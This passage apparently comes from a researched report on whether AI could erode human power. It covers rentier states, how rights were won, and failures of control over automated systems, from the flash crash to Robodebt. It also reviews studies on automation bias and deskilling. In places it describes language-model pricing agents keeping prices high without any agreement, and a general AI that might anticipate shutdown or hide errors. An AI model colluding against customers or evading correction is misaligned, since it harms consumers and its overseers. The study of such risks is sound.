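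Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected in the country where people use them. They want governments to adopt it soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The surcharge would protect public revenue, but a government that lived on it would resemble the rentier states that Irwin and colleagues warn about. They also exaggerate how badly people in rentier states live. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

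Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, an example they take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat ruled each of them for decades. In 1971, 159 of every thousand children born in Oman died young, and by 2010 only nine did. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who faced a serious threat of revolt bought support with schools and hospitals, while those who felt safe mostly enriched themselves. If they are right, a government can serve people whose work it doesn't need, but only while those people can threaten it.

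### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Two countries are too few to settle the question, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. The analysis controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's earlier level of democracy.

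Ross estimated that heavy reliance on oil, at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait, lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier explanation well, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than straight to the government. When Ross accounted for taxes, the effect of oil shrank by 17%. Low taxes may therefore be part of the reason oil harms democracy, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

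However, comparisons between countries can mislead. A badly governed country may have few other industries, which makes oil a large share of its economy. Dependence on oil and dictatorship would then go together because both follow from bad government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using records that go back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. The paper's statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also showed no sign of a resource curse. Ross reports in a footnote to his own paper that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries only with themselves.

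Ross and the economist Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), which used Haber and Menaldo's data but separated the years before and after about 1980. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so the governments there were hardly rentiers. Then those governments took over the oil fields or forced better terms. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

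Countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 case studies had no comparison group. Many oil countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

This reply is convincing because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, and before the 1970s much oil income did not. But the period after 1980 is short, and one worldwide wave of democratisation dominates it. The estimated effect is also modest. A large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score by one to five points out of a hundred over five years, depending on whether Andersen and Ross began the new period in 1980 or 1984.

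They also note other studies' findings that oil helps autocracies survive but on average has no effect on democracies. The evidence from oil therefore gives people in autocracies more reason than people in democracies to worry about AI. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

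Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It has since saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but they doubt that many countries can copy Norway, since few start with such strong institutions.

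*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with Congo, but one reader reasonably objected that the countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. The $24 trillion of Congolese minerals that Drago and Laine mention is also still in the ground, so it has not yet given anyone an income.

Norway is also weaker evidence about full automation than it first appears. Its institutions have survived a great deal of oil money, but the state has always needed its citizens. Oil provides only about a third of the state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes.

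### Soldiers, strikers and the vote

If institutions serve people because they need them, people should have gained rights when rulers needed them most. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive as they came to rely on their populations for taxes and armies. Britain fits this account. Before the First World War, about four in ten British men could not vote. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the war, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

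The need for soldiers seems to have affected taxes even more clearly. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries. They found strong evidence that fighting a war with a mass army led governments to tax large fortunes more heavily, but little evidence that extending the vote did. When the poor had to risk their lives, governments found it hard to refuse their demand that the rich should pay.

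Workers also used their bargaining power directly. In April 1893, Belgian workers held a general strike after parliament rejected votes for all men. Within days, parliament gave every adult man a vote, though men with property or education got extra votes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more generally that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. They argue that elites needed to make a lasting concession, because the poor would not trust a promise of higher spending that the elites could break once the danger passed.

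Other cases fit less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of petitions, with no war or general strike to force it. People can win rights by persuading others that they deserve them, and automation doesn't make that impossible.

The history of mass armies also suggests that rights can outlast the need for soldiers that helped create them. The United States ended conscription in 1973, most European countries had done so by 2011, and nobody lost the vote as a result. But taxes on the rich fell in many of these countries after the 1970s. Much else changed in those decades, but the contrast suggests that voting rights may be harder to lose than a generous share of the wealth. Governments also still needed their former conscripts as workers, so people had lost only one kind of leverage.

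Retired people keep their political influence without working or fighting. Democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence against the claim that governments look after only people who are useful to them. But pensioners are a minority whom the working majority can afford to support, and workers have a reason to support them because they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, the money would have to come from the owners of the machines, who would not have that reason to agree.

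### Would people let it happen?

People who notice they are losing power might well try to stop it. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios of gradual disempowerment largely ignore this. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of power, as when AI companies use their profits to win laws that increase those profits. Jedlička says they leave out feedback that counteracts it, as when people who lose their jobs elect a government that limits AI.

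Jedlička's argument starts from the fact that people act on what they believe is happening. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can collapse. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If enough people expect AI to take away their influence, they may organise against it before it does. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that is caused by the expectation of far more powerful AI and changes how AI develops before that more powerful AI exists.

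He also expects conflict between people who earn their living from AI and people who lose work or independence to it. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their trades. Farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

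Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI more lightly. Jedlička therefore thinks countries are more likely to go separate ways than all of humanity is to lose its influence together. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that countries that hold back on AI may become weaker than those that do not. But that pressure takes time to work, and a country that holds back could show others that they have a choice.

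Jedlička is right that a forecast of social change should include people's reactions, and that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict. But he makes them sound more one-sided than they are. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose taxes on AI, limits on its autonomy and better democratic institutions. They claim that such efforts could fail because the incentives to get around these measures grow with the value of what people give up.

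His historical examples prove that people resist, but not that resistance works. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The Swing rioters did better in some ways. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, threshing machines were not used as widely again after the riots. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the reform the next year, but it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, not to the labourers who had rioted.

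Jedlička himself accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, here the assumption that societies will always correct themselves because the ones we know best have done so until now.

The main reply to him is that resistance may weaken as people lose leverage. A strike hurts an employer only if the work stops. A riot threatens a government partly because the government cannot watch everyone and its soldiers may hesitate to shoot. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine use this reasoning to explain why Oman's path would be hard to repeat. They expect AI to let governments detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap drones to defeat any uprising. Even a ruler who made concessions could later withdraw them. They also suggest that power could come to depend on land, capital and control over AI instead of on people.

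This reply is more convincing about strikes and revolts than about elections. Voters do not need to threaten anyone if officials, police and the machines that work for them obey whoever wins. A democracy that automated its army could therefore remain a democracy, as long as nobody could turn the army against an election result. But it would no longer have soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, so much would depend on who could command the machines.

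Workers could also recognize the need for safeguards too late to win them. In Korinek and Suh's scenario in which machines learn to do everything within twenty years, wages rise slightly before they collapse. While wages were rising, workers would have the most power to demand safeguards but the least obvious reason to do so. By the time their pay fell, employers could manage without them. Jedlička's point about expectations offers some hope, because people can act on a danger they foresee. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike over AI while the studios still needed them to write scripts.

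## What happened to human control where machines already make decisions?

Some institutions handed decisions to machines years or decades ago. Programs trade shares, fly airliners for most of each journey, and play chess far better than any human. They have also calculated what people owe the state. Inquiries and studies of these fields show who set the machine's goal, who could notice an error, who could stop the machine, how long it took to stop, and who was harmed by the delay.

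### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

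Trading volume is a bad guide to how fast to sell in a panic. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. According to the official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

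By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, according to the official timeline quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, under a rule meant to prevent a cascade of sales. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 3:08 the contract had nearly regained its earlier price.

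Many individual shares fell further. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), as extracted in the AI Incident Database, reports over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The chair of the SEC told Congress that after the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, which affected 286 securities. Under that standard, an investor who had sold at half the earlier price still bore the loss.

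Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-speed traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before, so the crash did not require a malfunction. These traders and the slower firms that also bought and resold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

The pause worked before anyone understood the problem. The final findings are dated 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year.

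### Knight Capital's missing instruction

Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had a more ordinary software fault but took much longer to stop it. In late July 2012, a technician copied new trading software to seven of eight servers and missed the last one, and Knight had no rule requiring anyone to check. The eighth server still held a program that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned it on. The old program used to stop buying or selling when it completed a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that tracked how much of the order was complete and never retested the program.

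SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large holding build up in one account. |
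| The next 45 minutes | Engineers looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders. It had made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. |

Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. Its monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and nothing automatically stopped the orders when the account passed it. The firm could have disconnected the system at any time, but it had given its engineers no guidance on when to do so. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, and Knight merged with another trading firm that year.

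In both cases, people had set the goals and could in principle stop the programs. The exchange had decided in advance exactly what would trigger a pause and let a machine apply the rule, while Knight left its staff to work out what to do after the trouble had started.

### How well the circuit breakers have worked

American exchanges had adopted market-wide halts in 1988, but the fall of May 2010 was not broad enough to trigger them. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the rules that followed. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes after a sharp move in its price. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, so in 2013 they began instead to block trades outside a band around the share's recent average price. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the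 S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

These safeguards have sometimes made things worse. On 24 August 2015, shares fell worldwide on fears about China's economy. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Investors could not easily tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell so fast that they triggered 1,278 trading halts. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that an SEC study blamed opening procedures and trading rules for adding to the turmoil.

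The market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 triggered them four times in eight trading days, once just one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, advised by trading firms, so its members were judging their own rules. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices swung more widely just after trading resumed, but that the halts increased purchases of the hardest-hit shares and helped stabilise the market overall.

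On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A pause can interrupt a spiral of automatic selling, but investors who have a good reason to sell will still have it when trading resumes. On 6 November, South Korea's exchange stopped trading for the tenth time in 2026. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes that day's fall in share prices to worries about American spending on data centres, not to faulty programs.

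### Prices that no one agreed on

A price that is slightly too high is harder to notice than a crash. If two shops sell the same kettle, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which pushes the price down towards cost. Both would earn more if neither undercut. Competition law generally forbids shopkeepers to agree to keep prices up, but their pricing programs may set the same high prices without an agreement.

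Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn to keep prices high by trial and error. When one program cut its price, the other charged low prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them, which made undercutting unprofitable. These programs needed long and costly training, so some economists doubted that firms would use them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of them set prices for competing firms. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-term profit. The models were not told to avoid price wars and could communicate only through their prices, yet they soon set prices well above the competitive level. When the instructions merely repeated the importance of long-term profit, the firms earned almost as much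 as a monopolist would.

Fish and colleagues tested why this happened by rewinding some runs and replacing the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The model then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also reached high prices.

Whether pricing programs keep prices high depends on how sellers set them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that most standard learning programs ended near the competitive price when two firms sold identical goods, though some took millions of rounds. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round. When they instead received summaries of past results and chose a spread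 of prices to use over the next 25 rounds, competition drove prices down. A regulator would therefore have to examine the whole setup, not just the program's instructions.

These are laboratory markets, and evidence from real ones is thinner. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

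The people who set the goal here may be content with the result, and customers cannot see what the price would otherwise have been. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official's warning to companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But it remains hard to prove that anyone broke a law against agreements if no agreement was made.

### Pilots who had to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why automatic systems are hard to supervise. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask people to watch for faults, though nobody can concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators lose practice because they seldom do the task, and then have to take over when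 conditions are unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that least often need human help may require the most spending on operator training.

Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fits this description closely. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus's airspeed. The autopilot switched off at 2:10:05 a.m., leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings could no longer hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned but could not work out what was happening either, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

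The crew had full authority over the aircraft throughout, but France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the pilots never recognised the stall and that the speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computer rejected the readings, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

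Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to fight a system that many of them did not know existed. Boeing had added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times, but MCAS kept pushing it down, and the crash killed 189 people. The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them identify the problem, and they switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely.

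A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. Its pilots knew about MCAS and had at first switched off the motor, as Boeing advised. Countries around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

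Flying has nevertheless become far safer as machines have taken over most of it. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) put the worldwide risk at one death per 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Some of the improvement came from better engines, weather forecasts and training rather than automation.

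Aviation also corrects itself unusually well. Aircraft carry recorders, independent investigators publish what they find, and regulators can change every aircraft of a type. Within three months of the crash of Air France flight 447, which killed everyone on board, European regulators had ordered airlines to replace most speed sensors of the kind it carried. Passengers never had any control over the autopilot, but an institution with the power and the motive to learn from the crash protected those who flew later.

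### Debts that officials chose to believe

In two welfare scandals, people used simple computer systems to make unfair or unlawful demands, and then spent years defending the results.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and recovered it from those it thought had claimed wrongly. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and for years one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but had no information on why those applications had scored high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

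The model could flag families for investigation, but officials decided what each family owed. They applied the law so strictly that parents who could not prove they had paid a small share of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. In some cases officials did not need a model to suspect everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

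Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had criticised the tax authority's treatment of about 230 families in 2017, three years after it stopped their allowances. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

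Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used only simple division to estimate people's income. Welfare payments there depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. The welfare department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they honestly claimed benefits. The calculation spread their annual income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden earnings while unemployed.

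Staff had used such averages before but had usually checked them with employers. The new scheme, which the government expanded in 2016, left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. It could start about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

Many people noticed the error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was unlawful unless legislation changed. Some staff also objected. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a judgment would have been public and harder to ignore. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

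A judge later found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had to repay what it had collected and agreed to pay compensation. The Commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

Some officials may have trusted the outputs because they came from a computer, a tendency called automation bias. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because lawyers and tribunals had told the department it was wrong. Ministers wanted savings, and admitting the error would have removed them. A person with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but automation let the department make it hundreds of thousands of times before a court stopped it.

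### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have lost their task to machines more completely than pilots or officials have. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried a form of chess in which each player could consult a program, and for a while a person and a program together were stronger than either alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method for deciding which program to trust in each position.

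This advantage faded as the programs improved. In a large 2017 tournament of this kind, a program playing without human help came first, and the best team of people and programs tied for third. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A person can hardly improve on a program that almost never makes a losing mistake, and may weaken its play by overruling it.

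Yet people still run chess. The international federation sets the rules, bans players from using programs during ordinary tournaments, and awards the world champion title only to people. When programs became good enough to analyse an unfinished game overnight, organisers stopped adjourning games until the next day. Arbiters search players for hidden devices, and websites compare suspected cheaters' moves with the moves a program recommends. Chess.com has over 200 million registered members, while games between programs attract few spectators, even though programs play much better than people.

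Chess players kept control because tournaments exist to find out which people play best. Airline passengers want to reach their destination, so they have no reason to refuse an autopilot that is safer than a human pilot.

### Where control failed

| Case | Who set the goal | Who could notice an error | Who could stop the machine | Time to correction | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
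| Flash crash | An investment fund company | Traders, but too late to act by hand | The exchange, through an automatic rule | 5-second pause; prices recovered in about 20 minutes | Investors whose bad trades stood |
| Knight Capital | The firm | Staff who received the e-mails or watched the account | The firm | 45 minutes | Mainly the firm's owners |
| Pricing programs | Sellers | Hardly anyone | Sellers, who profit from high prices | Unknown | Customers |
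| Air France 447 | The airline and crew | The pilots, who misread the situation | The autopilot had already switched off | The crew never recovered in 4 minutes 23 seconds | 228 people killed |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing, regulators, and pilots who knew what to look for | Pilots, if they acted quickly; regulators | Over 4 months to ground it, then 20 months to return it to service | 346 people killed, and Boeing |
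| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament and the tax authority | Parents, lawyers and the ombudsman | Ministers and courts | At least 5 years | Over 40,000 parents and their children |
| Robodebt | Ministers and officials | Recipients, staff, lawyers and tribunals | Ministers and courts | About 4 years | Some 433,000 people, then taxpayers |
| Chess programs | Players and organisers | Opponents and arbiters | Arbiters and websites | From minutes to months for a cheat | Opponents of cheats |

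People set the goal in every case, and in most cases somebody could stop the machine. The share of the task a machine took over does not predict where control failed. Control failed in the Dutch case even though the model only picked files for officials to read, while chess programs took over the whole task of finding good moves without weakening people's control of the sport.

The obstacle to correction differed in each field. The flash crash was too fast for anyone to stop by hand. The pilots could not see what was wrong, and customers cannot see whether two pricing programs have stopped competing. In the welfare cases, the victims could often see the mistake, but they had to prove their innocence to the office that had made it, and courts took years to help them. It also mattered who was losing money. Knight lost its own money and stopped within the hour, whereas the Australian government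 was collecting other people's money and carried on for about four years.

Correction mostly came from outside the system, from the exchange, the aviation regulators, a Dutch ombudsman and an Australian court. The people closest to the machines, such as Knight's engineers and the pilots of flight 447, had the least time and sometimes the least information. Requiring a person to supervise a machine may therefore achieve little unless someone else can also intervene.

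These few cases cannot prove a general law. Most are famous because something went badly wrong, and investigators could describe them only because somebody eventually noticed. The table cannot include harmful errors that nobody has discovered, so it may make human control look better than it is.

### How far bounded systems can guide us

These systems were also narrow, which made them easier to replace. Airlines flew other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, and Australia could go back to checking income with employers. If one kind of AI system did much of the work in a country's hospitals, banks and ministries, switching it off might cause more immediate harm than its errors, and there might be no trained staff to take over.

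None of these machines tried to prevent its own correction. The selling program of 2010 had no information that the exchange could pause the market, and MCAS had no way to influence the FAA. A general system that pursues a goal over many steps might anticipate an attempt to stop it, as Bostrom argues, or hide an error that would lead people to intervene. But a system can be hard to correct without plans of its own, because the companies and departments that own it can hide problems or avoid scrutiny. Boeing kept MCAS out of the manual, and Australian officials avoided a public ruling on their method.

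Outside help might also become less independent. Australia's judges did not rely on income averaging to decide whether it was lawful. If judges, journalists and regulators all came to rely on similar AI models, they might make the same mistakes as the systems they were supposed to check.

General systems could also make some of these failures less likely. A current language model could have read Knight's 97 e-mails and warned someone before the market opened, which would have helped because nobody there had understood the warning in them. A model could also easily explain why annual income is a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight, but that would have helped much less in Australia, where the department had already heard the explanation from its own lawyers.

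## Do people keep their own judgement when they rely on AI?

Courts and regulators can correct a machine's mistake only after someone doubts its output, and often that is one person looking at a screen. Automation bias, or trusting a machine over other evidence, can stop that person from doubting, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. Deskilling, or losing a skill by leaving it to a machine, can leave the person unable to tell that anything is wrong. For example, after ten years of using the app, the driver may no longer know the way across town.

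Losing a skill or trusting a machine does not always leave people worse off. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to understand their situation or act on their values. It gives the example of navigating by the stars, which few people miss. Trusting a machine can also be the better policy overall. Someone who always believes a calculator will sometimes accept a wrong answer after mistyping a sum, but would make more mistakes by doing every sum by hand.

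### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

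People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles. When it was wrong on one of these, they followed its answer 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

The 80% overstates how much judgement people gave up, because many of them would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure, and it is smaller than the 25-point gain from correct answers. If the chatbot is right with probability p and people treat it as they did here, then:

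expected accuracy = 31.5% + 39.5% × p

This is higher than the score of people working alone whenever p is above about 0.36, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score. But people's success now depended on whether the chatbot was right, and they mostly could not tell when it was wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants, who were free to decline to answer, almost stopped doing so when they had AI advice. When the advice was wrong and no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to abandon correct answers. Paying for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more often. Shaw and Nave also tried payment, combined with immediate feedback on each answer. This made people far more likely to reject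 wrong answers but did not remove the effect, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

Whether people keep their own judgement may depend most on whether they get feedback on the AI's answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. For some participants the assistant always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the correct assistant 67% of the time and the incorrect one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the correct assistant 38% of the time and the incorrect one 48% of the time.

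Similar students had answered only 47% of these two-option questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant's answers against. People may resist the assistant better in subjects they know. In another of the experiments, though, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, even when they received feedback.

A programmer whose code crashes gets feedback within seconds, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage may never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

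### Finding polyps without the software

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps before they can become cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas, a common type of polyp that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

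Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed before and after, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors.

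A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
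|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so doctors could become less attentive soon after they start using AI and recover once they stop. Another study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when software marks polyps for them, which could explain such a lapse. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it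 enough to lose anything.

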